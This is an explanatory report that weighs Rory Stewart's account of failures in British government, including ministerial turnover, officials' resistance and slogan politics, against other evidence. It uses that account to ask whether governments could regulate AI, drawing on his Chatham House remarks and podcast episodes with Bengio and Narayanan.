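# Rory Stewart on whether governments are competent to handle AI

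## What did Rory Stewart conclude about British government from working in it?

Rory Stewart (born 1973) is a British writer, broadcaster and former Conservative politician. He joined the Foreign Office after Oxford, served in Indonesia and Montenegro, walked across Afghanistan in early 2002, and helped run a province of southern Iraq after the 2003 invasion. Later he founded a charity in Kabul and taught at Harvard. From 2010 to 2019 he was the MP for Penrith and The Border, a large rural constituency in the north of England. He held five ministerial posts between 2015 and 2019. The first four covered the environment, international development, Africa and prisons, and in the last he sat in the cabinet as international development secretary. He ran for the party leadership in 2019, lost to Boris Johnson, resigned from the government, and left the party and Parliament within months. In 2022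 he and Alastair Campbell, Tony Blair's former press chief, started a podcast, The Rest Is Politics, which The Irish Times (2023) called the most popular political podcast in the UK. His memoir, *Politics on the Edge*, was published in September 2023.

The memoir is largely about why governments get so little done, and it assumes some knowledge of how British government works. Voters in each constituency elect one member of Parliament (MP). MPs vote on laws, and the party that can command a majority of them forms the government. The prime minister picks ministers, mostly from that party's MPs, to run all or part of a ministry, and moves or dismisses them in periodic reshuffles. On paper, ministers decide policy, and civil servants, who are permanent and politically neutral, advise them and carry it out. Civil servants and the central ministries they staff are together called Whitehall. State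 capacity is a government's practical ability to decide on a policy and carry it out, and it depends on people, knowledge, money and authority. Stewart thinks Britain has much less of it than the formal arrangement suggests.

The economic historian Robert Skidelsky (2023) observed in *The New Anatomy of Britain* that Stewart offers no grand theory and finds most of the trouble in how things get done rather than in what governments set out to do. Stewart makes his complaints through stories, but most of them fall into four groups, which this report calls the four faults: ministers lack knowledge of their subjects, prime ministers move them too soon, parties reward loyalty and slogans, and ministers do not control their ministries.

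### The four faults

In 2011 Britain had thousands of troops in Afghanistan and needed a new defence secretary. Stewart counted 50 Conservative colleagues with some military experience, among them a full colonel and former members of the special forces. David Cameron, the prime minister, instead chose Philip Hammond, the transport secretary, who by Stewart's account had never visited Afghanistan. The Irish Times' *Cult of the gifted amateur persists* (2023) retells the episode and includes Stewart's concessions that Hammond was able, that experts often get things wrong, and that a fresh pair of eyes can help. Stewart still thought it "close to insane" to believe that military knowledge had nothing to add in the middle of a war.

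In Stewart's account, prime ministers choose ministers for reasons other than what they know, and nobody then trains them. His own first appointment went the same way. In *Rory Stewart’s path to power*, a published extract from the memoir, he recalls Cameron glancing down and offering him a job dealing with "issues like… farming". The chief of staff added that it was probably more the environment. Neither man told him why he had the job or what he should do in it. In an October 2023 talk at Chatham House, the London foreign affairs institute, he described answering for the government in Parliament within a day of taking over a new brief. Asked about civil war in Burundi, he would read out a line about the Arusha Accords that somebody had put in his folder, though he couldn't say which countries bordered Burundi.

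An ignorant minister can learn, given time, but ministers are moved too often. Stewart's longest post lasted eighteen months, and his shortest, the cabinet job, less than three months. Grant Shapps, who became defence secretary two weeks before the memoir appeared, was in his fifth cabinet post in about a year. What each minister learns is also lost, because there is no handover. Dan Rogerson had held the environment brief for a year and a half before Stewart, but left only a plastic comb in a desk drawer. Officials who had been managing every hour of Rogerson's diary a month earlier were not sure what he was doing now, and promised to prepare a note on what he had been trying to achieve. The useful briefing came from Rogerson's predecessor, Richard Benyon, who knew the job well but had been demoted by Cameron.

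Stewart's complaint about loyalty begins with the whips, the party managers who instruct MPs how to vote. He reckons that an MP exercises no judgement in 98% of votes. He once meant to vote against a plan for an elected House of Lords, and George Osborne, then chancellor, stopped him on the way. *Rory Stewart is a fish out of water* (Mullin, 2023) quotes the memoir, in which Osborne offered him promotion in ten days if he fell into line, and none for the rest of that parliament if he did not. Stewart voted against the plan and stayed on the back benches until after the 2015 election. When a few hundred ambitious people face that bargain for years, the ones who reach office are those who never rebelled. Cameron called them "team players". Stewart thinks the sorting starts even earlier, since in a safe seat some 30 or 40 party activists largely decide who the MP will be. He does accept that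 whipping has a respectable defence, because people vote for a party and its manifesto and may reasonably resent an MP who then blocks it.

Stewart concluded that loyal politicians learn to produce announcements. Liz Truss, his first boss as a minister, asked him for a ten-point plan for the national parks. He proposed to visit the parks, consult their heads and report within four weeks. She gave him three days, because the plan had to be in the Telegraph on Friday, and dictated the first three points on the spot. Stewart described the result as "only a press release, masquerading as a plan".

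On his first day at the Department for International Development (DFID), which ran Britain's overseas aid, Stewart said he would like to speak to the heads of the ten or so country offices in his area. "Why on earth would you want to do that, Minister?" replied the director general, a senior official, who asked if it was for press releases or speeches. Stewart believed the office heads worked for him, but the director general believed that she managed them.

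Stewart thinks officials have sound reasons for their reluctance and are not acting out of malice. He told a Chatham House audience that included many former civil servants that ministers know little about their subjects and leave very quickly. An official who faithfully obeyed each one would change course every year. Working round ministers is therefore partly a sensible defence against ignorance and reshuffles, but officials also do it to the occasional minister who knows the subject.

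### Three cases

Stewart knew Afghanistan better than any other subject. He had lived there, written about it and advised Barack Obama's transition team on it, and he spoke one of its languages. At the end of his first week at DFID, in 2016, a team asked him to approve £76 million for training the Afghan police. He refused. He thought the force was irredeemably corrupt, and it was losing close to 30% of its men a year. By his figure, the United States had already spent $12 billion on the Afghan police and army, with almost nothing to show for it. Only one of the people briefing him had served in the country, in a junior post. He offered to spend the money on health or education instead. Suspecting that the British ambassador would try to go over his head, he wrote to three cabinet ministers and had the attempt blocked. Three months later the ambassador got the money through the National Security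 Council. Stewart still does not know why, but guesses that somebody had already promised it to the Afghan president.

Findings by the official aid watchdog, the Independent Commission for Aid Impact (ICAI), support the substance of Stewart's criticism. In *UK aid to Afghanistan*, ICAI gave the whole Afghan programme an amber-red score, partly for unrealistic objectives. It called £252 million spent on Afghan police salaries a "questionable use of UK aid", citing extortion, torture and extrajudicial killings by the police, and found that the "highest levels of the UK government" had overruled attempts to stop the funding. Stewart spoke of training and ICAI of salaries, so the two sums may not belong to the same programme, but the criticisms are similar. The UK government replied that it had weighed the risks and judged that withdrawing would cause more insecurity and be worse for Afghans.

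I'd be slower to accept the case as proof that officials run the country.

Stewart would say that the National Security Council is no real check, even though it is a committee of senior ministers chaired by the prime minister. When it overruled a junior politician, the system appeared to work as it should, with more powerful politicians making the decision. But Stewart sat on the council in 2019, and Mullin quotes his verdict that there was "little I would have recognised as civilian control and accountability".

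About two months into the DFID job, Stewart noticed that he was approving more than £100 million a year for Yemen, where Britain had no diplomats or aid workers. He asked how anyone knew what happened to the money. Officials said they did "remote monitoring", which meant talking to Yemenis by Skype. He asked to see one of these conversations, two minutes long if they liked, and gave them up to four weeks. Four weeks later, more senior officials came to ask why he was so interested. Two months after that, he complained to the permanent secretary, the ministry's top official. A reshuffle moved him out of the job before he saw a conversation.

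Andrew Mitchell, a former development secretary, supported part of this account when he told a House of Commons committee that there were no British officials in Yemen at all and that the embassy was shut. Stewart's sum is a little higher than the public figures of the time. The government gave a figure of £85 million for 2015/16 in an answer reprinted in UKPOL's *Steve McCabe* (2016), and Stewart's own answer that July, in UKPOL's *Craig Whittaker* (2016), put the commitment so far for 2016–17 at £72 million. DFID also had checks besides Skype, since it sent its money through UN agencies and charities with people on the ground. Department for International Development's *Yemen Independent Monitoring Programme* describes a scheme for an outside organisation to visit about 100 aided communities a year, though it is unclear whether those visits had begun when Stewart asked. His account of the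 timing is also somewhat generous to himself, since by his own dates he went to the permanent secretary around the end of 2016 and did not change post until June 2017. The story is good evidence that a minister could not get a simple answer out of his department for months, but poor evidence that nobody was monitoring the money.

Stewart counts his work on prisons as a success. He says assaults had risen from 10,000 to 30,000 a year in five years, and four or five months of ordinary ministerial effort had changed little. In August 2018 he told the BBC, "I will quit if I haven't succeeded in 12 months", as quoted in *MoJ hits '10 Prisons' drugs and violence targets* (Dunton, 2019). Success meant less violence and fewer drugs in ten troubled prisons. He says the department then became much more active. He got an operations room, a special team, weekly data and experienced officers to coach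 the staff, and within nine months violence was well down.

The official figures compare June to August 2018 with April to June 2019:

| | Change in assaults per 1,000 prisoners |
|---|---|
| The ten prisons | down 16%, from 42.9 to 36.1 |
| All prisons nationally | down 8% |

These figures come from the Ministry of Justice's *Results from the 10 Prisons Project* (2019). Stewart had told the BBC that he wanted a fall of roughly 10 to 25%, according to Big Issue's *Would Rory Stewart have had to resign over the 10 Prisons Project?*, so he met his own test. If the ten prisons had only followed the national trend, their rate would still have fallen to about 39.5, so around half the improvement might have happened anyway. But auditors had found that about 10% of assaults went unrecorded before the project, and better recording afterwards would hide some of the real fall. The share of drug tests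 that were positive fell from 26.5% to 13.4%.

Seven of the ten prisons improved, but Hull stayed level and assaults rose at Nottingham and Wormwood Scrubs, according to the Ministry of Justice's *10 Prisons Project sees drops in violence and drugs* (2019). In the same release, the ministry credited more than £10 million of extra money, which bought body scanners, drug dogs and refurbished cells. Nobody can separate the effect of the money from the effect of Stewart's threat to resign, although he would say that the threat made the department act. Peter Dawson argued in the Prison Reform Trust's *PRT comment* (2019) that a very bad prison can always be pulled out of crisis for a while, and that overcrowding had not been addressed.

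The figures support Stewart on the direction and, more weakly, on the cause. They fit less well with his picture of ministers as helpless, since he got much of what he wanted in under a year. He did so by a method he deplores. He said at Chatham House that discussion and persuasion had failed, so he resorted to slogans and to bypassing his department by appealing to the public. He later used the same method to double DFID's spending on climate and the environment, announcing it on television first. He had left the prisons job before the results came in. Theresa May promoted him in May 2019, and by August the job had passed to Robert Buckland and then to Lucy Frazer, whose ministry closed the project.

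### Seriousness, and who has power

"Nine years in politics had been a shocking education in lack of seriousness," Stewart writes near the end of his memoir, in a passage that the historian Peter Hennessy quotes in *Ultimately a study in pain*. He describes a culture that prized campaigning over governing, opinion polls over policy debates, and announcements over implementation. When The Irish Times asked him what he meant by a lack of seriousness, he said that all parties care about getting elected and beating the opposition but spend very little time worrying about the problems of governing, which leads to easy answers and great confidence.

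Seriousness in this sense has little to do with intelligence. Stewart credits Truss with a genius for "exaggerated simplicity", and thinks this is why Cameron promoted her. He thinks a serious politician keeps asking whether something will work and can bear to look unsure. He criticises himself too. Kirkus Reviews quotes his feeling that the longer he stayed, "the stupider and the less honourable" he became. He also believes that things used to be better, and points to television interviews with Harold Wilson in the early 1970s. But a thoughtful manner in an interview is weak evidence of how well Wilson's ministries ran.

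At Chatham House, a former civil servant told Stewart that officials did not feel powerful either, and asked who did. He replied that "there isn't any power anywhere". Journalists, he said, think politicians have it, politicians think business has it, and business thinks journalists have it. His example was HS2, the high-speed railway. By his figures, its cost rose from £20 billion to over £104 billion as MPs won tunnels and diversions for their areas, and nobody could say at any point that the line only made sense at the original price.

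This is consistent with the Afghan story, in which somebody plainly had enough power to beat him, if a great many people can stop or divert something but almost nobody can see it through. Stewart's account suggests this distinction, though he does not quite put it that way himself. Duncan Green (2024), in *Book Review*, wrote that the memoir places real power with civil servants, the prime minister, or somewhere "simply unfathomable", and noted that Stewart expected each new job to give him the levers that the last one had lacked.

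The memoir covers floods, aid, prisons and Brexit, and very little of it concerns technology. Stewart campaigned for better broadband in Cumbria as a backbencher. In Cheltenham during the 2015 election, the party's new software, built on shopping data, sent him to a house with a Labour poster in the window, and in three hours he found one possible Conservative voter. AI is mentioned in passing as part of the same campaign. Truss talks about hackathons and the billions of pounds' worth of data in her ministry. Stewart's views on AI come almost entirely from what he has said since leaving office.

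## What has Stewart said about AI, and does he think governments can regulate it?

Stewart called for AI regulation in October 2023, in the same Chatham House talk where he told his stories about Yemen and the Afghan police. Chatham House's *Independent Thinking* (2023) describes the event as being about the dangers of populism and the state of British politics. AI came up only twice, late in the event, when Stewart was answering the audience.

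The first time, a questioner from the opinion research group More in Common asked who would be accountable for truth in the coming election year, given bots and deepfakes (fabricated recordings of real people). Stewart replied that AI was going to make things "much, much worse". He said Twitter and Facebook had already amplified the worst parts of human nature, but that this was nothing compared with what AI would do for bad actors before the next election. He predicted that AI would determine the 2024 US presidential election, and that the same would be true across Europe within a few months. He said anyone who doubted this was not spending enough time with the advanced models.

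Stewart wanted social media algorithms to stop rewarding extremism, newspapers to behave less recklessly, and AI to be "very, very thoughtfully regulated almost immediately". He did not say who should regulate it or what the rules should require.

Later a questioner from the Slovenian embassy asked what populism was doing to international organisations. Stewart said that AI, climate and global security all need many countries to cooperate, and that this cooperation was "crumbling around us". In his view this was partly because the G7, a club of rich democracies, had lost economic weight. It had about 70% of the world economy in the 1970s. By 2023, on his figures, it was no bigger than the BRICS group (Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa) after adjusting for prices, so the United States could no longer assume that it had a coalition behind it. He also blamed populism. He thinks it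 is at heart isolationist, and that moderate governments tend to continue what populists begin, as Biden did when he carried out the withdrawal from Afghanistan that Trump had pressed for. If that is right, cooperation on AI would not recover just because populists lost an election.

### The election forecast

Some of what Stewart feared did happen. In January 2024, voters in New Hampshire got phone calls in which a clone of Joe Biden's voice told them not to vote in the primary. But Stewart had forecast that AI would decide the election, and there is no good evidence that it did.

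Trump won the national vote by about 1.5 percentage points. His combined margin in Pennsylvania, Michigan and Wisconsin, the three states that would have given Kamala Harris the presidency, was about 230,000 votes. Judging by those margins alone, almost any influence could have decided the result. But the country swung about six points towards Trump compared with 2020, and the swing was smaller in the contested states, where the campaigns spent most of their money, than in safe ones such as New York and California. Any effect of AI-driven campaigning would probably have been largest where people were paying for it. This is weaker evidence against fakes that spread everywhere at once, which nobody has a good way to measure. Inflation and an unpopular incumbent explain a broad national swing much more easily than AI does.

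That evening, Stewart also told the audience flatly that Keir Starmer would be the next prime minister, which seems at odds with the European half of his forecast. He was right about Starmer, but if he could be that sure nine months ahead, he can't have expected AI to decide the British election.

In June 2024, a few weeks before the British general election, the law firm Mishcon de Reya interviewed Stewart, and a man who had run digital campaigning for a Conservative MP asked how elections could be made to reward seriousness. In the transcript, *In conversation with Rory Stewart* (2024), he answers that soundbites in American politics had shrunk from about 90 seconds in the 1950s to 15 by the late 1980s, well before social media. He adds that Labour had just spent close to £1 million on social media advertising in five days. He says public opinion was once shaped like a bell, with most voters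 in the middle, until algorithms made it more like a U. This explanation of political decline does not mention AI. The omission may not mean much in a live interview, but only eight months earlier he had said that AI would determine elections within months.

The mechanism in Stewart's October 2023 argument is still plausible. If algorithms that only choose which posts people see can polarize opinion, then machines that also write the posts could make it worse. One election in which AI was not decisive doesn't refute this, but it does count against Stewart's sense of how soon it would happen, which was also the basis for his call for nearly immediate regulation.

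### The AI series

Stewart returned to the subject at length in December 2025, in a series for paying members of The Rest Is Politics. He presented it with Matt Clifford, a technology entrepreneur who had advised the government on AI and written its AI action plan. Only clips are available without a subscription, so the public record is mostly the questions the podcast used to advertise each episode. It is hard to tell from these what Stewart believes, though they give a fair idea of what the presenters thought worth discussing.

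In *How Will AI Change The World?*, Campbell (2025) trailed the first episode by asking why AI gets so little attention. Stewart's view in the memoir that politicians focus on elections and neglect the problems of governing would be one answer, though the trailer does not make that connection. "So little attention" also needs qualifying, because one of the two presenters had written a national plan on AI.

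The same trailer includes the claim that investment in AI rose a billionfold in twelve years. That can't be right for money, because a billionfold increase on even a few hundred dollars would be hundreds of billions, and investors were already spending far more than a few hundred dollars in 2013. The figure is about right for the computing power used to train the largest models, which is probably what was meant.

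The second episode, a week later, was about work. The Rest Is Politics (2025) billed it as a discussion of whether AI is a real productivity revolution or a bubble, whether any jobs are safe, and whether Britain can harness the technology or will fall behind. If many jobs are at risk, a government has to retrain people, support them while they look for work, and change what schools teach. This is mostly the slow delivery of public services, with very little regulation in the usual sense. Stewart had already told his Chatham House audience that he thought the governments he served in had failed to raise productivity or transform education.

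In January 2026 the guest was Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, for helping to develop deep learning, the method behind modern AI. He has since become one of the best-known scientists warning that AI could escape human control. Campbell (2026), in *Will AI End Humanity?*, asked whether people should keep building AI if it had even a 1% chance of destroying them.

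A 1% chance of killing all eight billion people is, in expected deaths, the same as killing 80 million for certain, and no government would license a product on those terms. But nobody can measure the actual risk, because there are no past cases to count, and experts who have thought hard about it give estimates that differ by a factor of a hundred or more. If one country stops developing AI and the others carry on, the risk may barely fall, and the country that stopped loses the benefits.

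So a government that accepted Bengio's premise would have to be able to refuse a company permission before any harm had happened. It would have to rely on technical evidence that specialists dispute, while the company pointed to its competitors. Then it would have to persuade rival governments to do the same. This would be extremely hard for the ministers in Stewart's memoir, who do not know their subjects and will probably have left their posts before anyone finds out whether they were right.

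Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton and another guest that January, has a very different view of AI. He thinks of it as an ordinary technology, like electricity or the internet, in the sense that its effects arrive over decades as firms and public bodies work out how to use it. An impressive new model does not change a hospital immediately, because the hospital still has to test it, pay for it, train its staff and decide who is liable when it goes wrong. Those delays give people time to notice problems and fix them.

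On this view a government needs medical regulators who can judge an AI that reads scans, financial regulators who can judge one that approves loans, and so on across dozens of fields. It also needs good cyber defences and public services that can cope when something fails. It doesn't need the power to halt the technology. Each of these jobs leaves more room for error than Bengio's, since a mistake can be corrected. But there are many of them, they go on for years, and most are dull. A minister who lasts eighteen months and needs something for Friday's newspaper has little reason to do them. Under Narayanan's premise the state has more time, but it is not much more likely to use that time well, at least if Stewart is right about how politicians spend theirs.

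The public part of the March 2026 episode was about war. In *The Future of Warfare*, Campbell (2026) asked whether Europe was "sleepwalking into American AI dependency" and who is really in control once armed forces depend on AI. The episode's title set Anthropic against OpenAI, both American companies, which illustrates the concern. A European government that relies on an American model for military work depends on a company's terms of use and on the US government's goodwill. To reduce that dependence, it can pay for models, chips and power stations at home, or sign contracts and hope they hold in a crisis. Building at home is a long and very expensive project, and Stewart's account of HS2 describes what happens to such projects in Britain. Signing contracts requires officials who understand the systems well enough to know what they are buying. Either way, the government has to decide which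 choices a human must make and be able to check that a human is making them.

Stewart and Campbell have continued to discuss the industry on the main podcast. An episode on 26 November 2026 covered the return of Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, which makes most of the chips used for AI. None of the published notes show either man backing a particular rule or regulator.

### Fast and careful

Stewart has explicitly connected AI with one failure of government, the breakdown of cooperation between countries, but he has not publicly connected it with failures of domestic government. At Chatham House he described ministers who could not get a simple answer from their own officials, and then called for AI to be regulated thoughtfully and almost immediately, without saying whether those ministers could do it.

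Stewart's own stories suggest that governments would struggle to regulate AI, because the state he describes is sometimes quick and sometimes careful but seldom both. He says promises made on television worked for him where patient persuasion failed. His promise on prisons worked fairly well because a ministry can count assaults every week. A minister who promised on television to make AI safe within twelve months would have no such number to track, and would most likely produce something like the ten-point plan that Liz Truss wanted for the national parks.

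He also did not expect much improvement from the next government, which would have to write any AI law in the next few years. In June 2024, with Labour about to take office, he told Mishcon de Reya that the incoming ministers were mostly young people who had never run anything and owed their places to unwavering loyalty. He said the country would expect leadership that they would be "entirely unable to provide".

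Stewart is pessimistic about what governments can do, but he doesn't seem to think regulation is impossible. At Chatham House he said that there is no power anywhere, and that no health secretary could have any real effect on the health service in 24 months. But when Bronwen Maddox, who was chairing, asked whether democracies could still solve their own problems, he said it was "not hopeless". He was thinking mainly of beating populists at elections, so the remark is weak evidence of his views on AI. His account of his own record is better evidence that he thinks governments can get things done. He takes credit for cutting prison violence, doubling spending on climate and bringing in the charge on plastic bags, though he considers all of these small next to what needed doing.

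The bag charge is the only one of the three that is a rule for private companies. The government told shops to charge, and they did, so it did not have to run anything itself. AI companies would also do most of the work of complying with regulation, but checking their claims about a model takes scarce and expensive specialists, whereas anybody can see whether a shop has charged for a bag.

Stewart did not say in either talk that AI regulation should wait until government is reformed, though he may think so. He would give ministers at least two years in post and three weeks of training before they start, and he would like half the cabinet to know what they are talking about. He told Mishcon de Reya that the civil service matters most, since it really runs the country, and that anyone who wanted a better Britain "in 20 years' time" would recruit and train better officials now. But he wanted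 AI regulation almost immediately. The reform he puts above all the others, moving power from London to mayors and councils, hardly bears on the problem, because Greater Manchester could not set terms for an AI company in California.

The remaining possibility is that Stewart thinks regulation is necessary however badly the state does it. This reading is closest to his words, because he attached no condition to his demand for regulation. It also matches how he behaved in office, where he tackled prison violence with the department he had. But "very, very thoughtfully" doesn't fit well with accepting a bad law. His public remarks support, at most, the view that governments must regulate AI now and must do it well. He hasn't explained how they would manage that.

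How much this matters depends a good deal on which of his guests is right. If Bengio is, a crude rule that delays a dangerous model may do far more good than a careful one that arrives too late, and Stewart should probably give up on "thoughtfully" before "immediately". If Narayanan is right, there is time to do better, and a hasty rule could do real damage by locking in early mistakes or protecting the largest companies from competition. Stewart's demand for both speed and care makes most sense if the danger is close and bad rules would also do harm. That may well be the situation, but a government like the one he describes would be least useful in it.

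## Is his account of ministers, officials and Parliament accurate?

Stewart's complaint about turnover is his best supported. For example, four people ran the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), the ministry that dealt with AI, between February 2023, when Rishi Sunak created it, and July 2026, when Andy Burnham became prime minister and abolished it.

| Secretary of state | In post | Length | Relevant background |
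|---|---|---|---|
| Michelle Donelan | 7 February 2023 to 5 July 2024 (on leave 28 April to 20 July 2023) | 17 months | Universities minister, then culture and digital secretary for five months; earlier, marketing |
| Chloe Smith (maternity cover for Donelan) | 28 April to 20 July 2023 | 12 weeks | Work and pensions secretary; no scientific or technical background |
| Peter Kyle | 5 July 2024 to 5 September 2025 | 14 months | Labour's science and technology spokesman for ten months; earlier, charity work |
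| Liz Kendall | 5 September 2025 to 20 July 2026 | 10 months | Work and pensions secretary; earlier, a think tank and a job with a senior Labour politician |

Donelan's and Kendall's dates come from their official biographies, *The Rt Hon Michelle Donelan* and *The Rt Hon Liz Kendall MP*, and Kyle served between them. Leaving out Smith, three people held the post in 1,259 days, an average of 420 days, or about fourteen months. Including Smith lowers the average to 315 days. None served the two years that Stewart thinks should be the minimum.

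Stewart blames reshuffles, but only Kyle left in an ordinary one. Donelan lost her post when voters removed her party from office, and Kendall lost hers when Labour changed its leader. Some turnover of this kind is unavoidable in any democracy, though each new minister still has to learn the job from the beginning.

Junior ministerial posts were less stable. Keir Starmer's government created a post of minister for digital identity in January 2026. Josh Simons held it for seven weeks and James Frith for twenty, and then the post disappeared too. The AI brief was more stable. Kanishka Narayan became the junior minister for AI in September 2025, and Burnham kept him on the subject and made him the first AI minister to attend cabinet, as Stanciuc reported in *Kanishka Narayan becomes the UK’s first cabinet-level AI minister* (2026).

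Ministers outside technology also change often. Slater (2022), in *Fixing Whitehall's broken policy machine*, recalls serving four education secretaries between 2016 and 2020 as the top official at the Department for Education. Donelan was later education secretary for two days. McAlary and Bryer (2026), in *Ministers reflect on the civil service*, find that ministerial careers are getting shorter. Their study for the Institute for Government, a think tank, draws on the institute's record of every minister since 1979.

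Officials change jobs almost as often as ministers, but Stewart says much less about this. Slater cites the institute's 2019 finding that, in six ministries, four in ten senior officials had been in their jobs for less than a year. Managers were also encouraging mid-ranking policy officials to move on after eighteen months, only four months longer than the average technology secretary lasted. The figures are old, but McAlary and Bryer still describe high turnover as a persistent problem. David Lidington, a former justice secretary, told the institute about long-serving ministers who had to supply the institutional memory that officials should have provided.

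The problem is also much older than Stewart suggests. In 1968 Lord Fulton reported to Harold Wilson that key officials rarely stayed in one job for more than two or three years, and that the civil service still idealised the "gifted layman". Stewart describes the Wilson years as a time when bright ministers had their officials' respect. He may be right about the ministers, but Fulton found much the same amateurism that Stewart complains of now.

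Prime ministers can move whole ministries as easily as they move people. Burnham broke up the technology ministry, DSIT, sending science to the business ministry, digital services to the culture ministry, and AI strategy to the centre of government. In much of continental Europe, such a change would need new law and might take years, according to Kattel's *The Moving Ministry* (2026). Dunlop, in *Demolishing DSIT risks losing focus, expertise and coordination*, argues that Burnham broke up the ministry just as it had got through the disruption of being set up. She concedes that it had struggled at first to make other ministries listen, which is a fair reason for moving AI closer to the prime minister. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee, warned that the ministries taking over the work might not have the capacity to give it enough attention, according to Civil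 Service World's *Abolishing DSIT risks 'overloading' other departments, committee chair warns* (2026).

### What ministers and officials know

None of the four technology secretaries had worked in science or technology. Kendall, for example, had worked at the Institute for Public Policy Research, a think tank, and then for Harriet Harman, according to UKTN's *Who is new Tech Secretary Liz Kendall?* (2025).

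Smith describes her handover from Donelan in the Institute for Government's *Chloe Smith*, the transcript of an interview about her career. She had a week or ten days to prepare, which she calls "luxurious" by the standards of government. Donelan gave her a list of what needed doing, and Smith wrote her a letter at the end summarising what she had done. They could do this because everyone knew the dates in advance. Smith says a minister normally gets a phone call and starts five minutes later, which supports Stewart's complaint that ministers get no handover.

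Paul Scully, a junior technology minister until November 2023, had an even stranger start in government, which makes Stewart's story of Cameron offering him "issues like… farming" easier to believe. In the Institute for Government's *Paul Scully*, he recalls Boris Johnson ringing in 2020 to make him science minister and asking him to do "ARPA, DARPA or whatever it's called". Johnson meant ARIA, a new research agency. He also had the wrong job in mind, and Scully turned out to be minister for small business. Scully was also minister for London, but nobody gave him a brief for the role, and in almost four years he never had a meeting with the secretary of state who was nominally his boss for it.

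Scully doesn't think his lack of a technology background mattered, though somebody on Twitter asked whether he even knew what "software as a service" was. In his view, good leaders have people around them who "do the detail". Smith called her approach "lay leadership", meaning that the scientists would supply the science and she would be "the democrat in the room".

This is the usual argument against Stewart on expertise, and it has considerable merit. DSIT covered everything from online safety to satellites, so no minister could have been an expert in all of it, and a specialist in one part might have neglected the rest. By her account, Smith also set the AI safety summit in motion and recruited the head of a new AI taskforce in twelve weeks. But she adopted lay leadership mainly because she "didn't have the time" for anything else. Earlier she had spent about a decade, on and off, as minister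 for the constitution, and by the end she was often the longest-serving expert in the room. She says there is "great value" in knowing a subject that well.

Lay leadership also depends on officials knowing the subject, and often they don't. In 2017 Slater took over the national apprenticeships programme, which had two teams. The head of delivery knew apprenticeships thoroughly but had little experience of ministers, while the head of policy was good with ministers but had no background in the subject. Slater describes this as normal. He merged the teams under the head of delivery, and when one of the policy staff objected that they had joined to do policy, he replied that he had thought they wanted to do apprenticeships.

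Specialist technical skills are scarcer still. The House of Commons Public Accounts Committee reported in March 2025 that the civil service had failed to fill about half of the digital and data jobs it advertised in 2024. Lord Freud, a former welfare minister, told the Institute for Government that by holding down pay, the service cuts itself off from "key parts" of the labour market. He said an organisation without the key skills can't perform, however well-meaning its people are.

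Slater's evidence about the Department for International Development, where Stewart had his argument about the Afghan police, counts against Stewart's account. Slater presents the department as a model for the rest of Whitehall. Independent reviewers in the mid to late 2000s ranked it first among all the ministries, and outsiders praised its staff for their technical expertise. It may have declined by 2016, or Stewart may have met an unusually weak team, but in either case his story is poor evidence about the ministry as a whole.

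The technical knowledge of MPs is harder to measure. Parliament has members who understand science, but many of them question ministers rather than become ministers. Onwurah, for example, is an engineer. When Kyle first appeared before the House of Lords Science and Technology Committee, whose chair was an engineer and whose members included the astronomer Martin Rees, he acknowledged that people present had "a lot more experience than me" in many of the areas under discussion (*Corrected oral evidence*, 2024).

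Patrick Vallance is the best counterexample. He had been the government's chief scientific adviser, and in July 2024 Starmer put him in the House of Lords and made him science minister. He stayed for two years, longer than either of the secretaries of state he served under. So a prime minister can find a minister with deep knowledge, at least for a junior post.

### Loyalty and slogans

Slater's account of officials' work supports the complaint about slogans. He says that every December policy teams compile a list of "announceables", minor initiatives that ministers can announce in the hope that somebody will notice them because nothing else is going on. Liz Truss's plan for the national parks resembles these initiatives.

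The evidence on loyalty is thinner. Party leaders do punish rebels. Jesse Norman, who led the Conservative revolt against House of Lords reform in 2012, became a minister only after Cameron had gone. But 91 Conservatives, including Stewart, voted against the bill, and the government dropped it within a month. Stewart's account of how rebelling hurt him personally obscures how much power individually weak MPs can have when they act together.

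Donelan's career doesn't easily fit a simple rule that loyalty is rewarded. She had been a whip, as had Smith, which is what Stewart would predict. But she resigned as education secretary after two days to help force Johnson out, and two months later she was back in the cabinet under Truss. Perhaps ministers are rewarded for loyalty to whoever is about to win.

More politicians now go straight from university to a think tank, then to advising a minister, then to Parliament and office, and Slater agrees with those who think this has done harm. He is an experienced official, but this is his opinion, and he doesn't compare how these politicians perform with how others do. The main support for Stewart's larger claim, that rewarding loyalty fills the government with worse ministers, is still Stewart's own account.

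### Who controls a ministry

The former ministers in McAlary and Bryer's study disagree about whether officials do what ministers tell them. Michael Fallon, a former defence secretary, said officials would recommend one option, he would choose another, and they "would go off and do it". Matt Hancock compared being a cabinet minister to driving a Ferrari, because officials responded so fast that a stray remark could lead to a piece of work four weeks later. Baroness Fairhead, a former trade minister, remembered officials who said yes and then did nothing. Baroness Warsi told officials at the Foreign Office her priorities and heard "Yes, minister", but found that they had not necessarily changed their own.

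Unlike Fairhead and Warsi, Fallon and Hancock ran their ministries. Stewart was a junior minister in four of his five posts, so he may be describing what it is like to be one. But Ben Bradshaw was culture secretary, and his chief private secretary still thought the job was to defend the department against him. The former ministers may also have been a little too kind in their interviews, since they spoke on the record. The institute has also been interviewing people privately, and it describes ministers' trust in the civil service as "collapsing".

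Scully's account of the Post Office scandal is the closest match to Stewart's stories. The Post Office had prosecuted hundreds of its branch managers over shortfalls created by its own faulty software. When Scully took over the issue in 2020, officials told him that the government had not been a party to the court case and so had nothing to look into. He wanted an inquiry, and had to Google the different kinds himself. In Parliament, he sometimes went beyond his script and committed himself to more than his department had agreed. Stewart did something similar on a larger scale when he promised on the BBC to resign over prison violence. But Scully blamed inertia rather than hostility, and he says the officials became as committed to the inquiry as he was.

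Jeremy Greenstock, a former senior diplomat, heard Stewart's stories at Chatham House and told him that he did not recognise them from his own career. He added that he had been out of the civil service for twenty years and thought things had changed. In his view, politicians and officials have grown apart. He thinks that power has become harder to win, so politicians concentrate on their party headquarters, and that special advisers, the political appointees who work for ministers, have come between ministers and officials.

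Greenstock contradicts Stewart less than he seems to. Stewart dates the trouble from the late 1990s, and Greenstock spent most of his last years in the service away from Whitehall, as ambassador to the United Nations in New York. They differ more about the cause, because a gap between two professions would frustrate even a minister who knew the subject and stayed for years. Smith's experience counts a little against Stewart's account of advisers, since she found them most useful when she had a difficult bill to pass and everybody was working towards the same goal.

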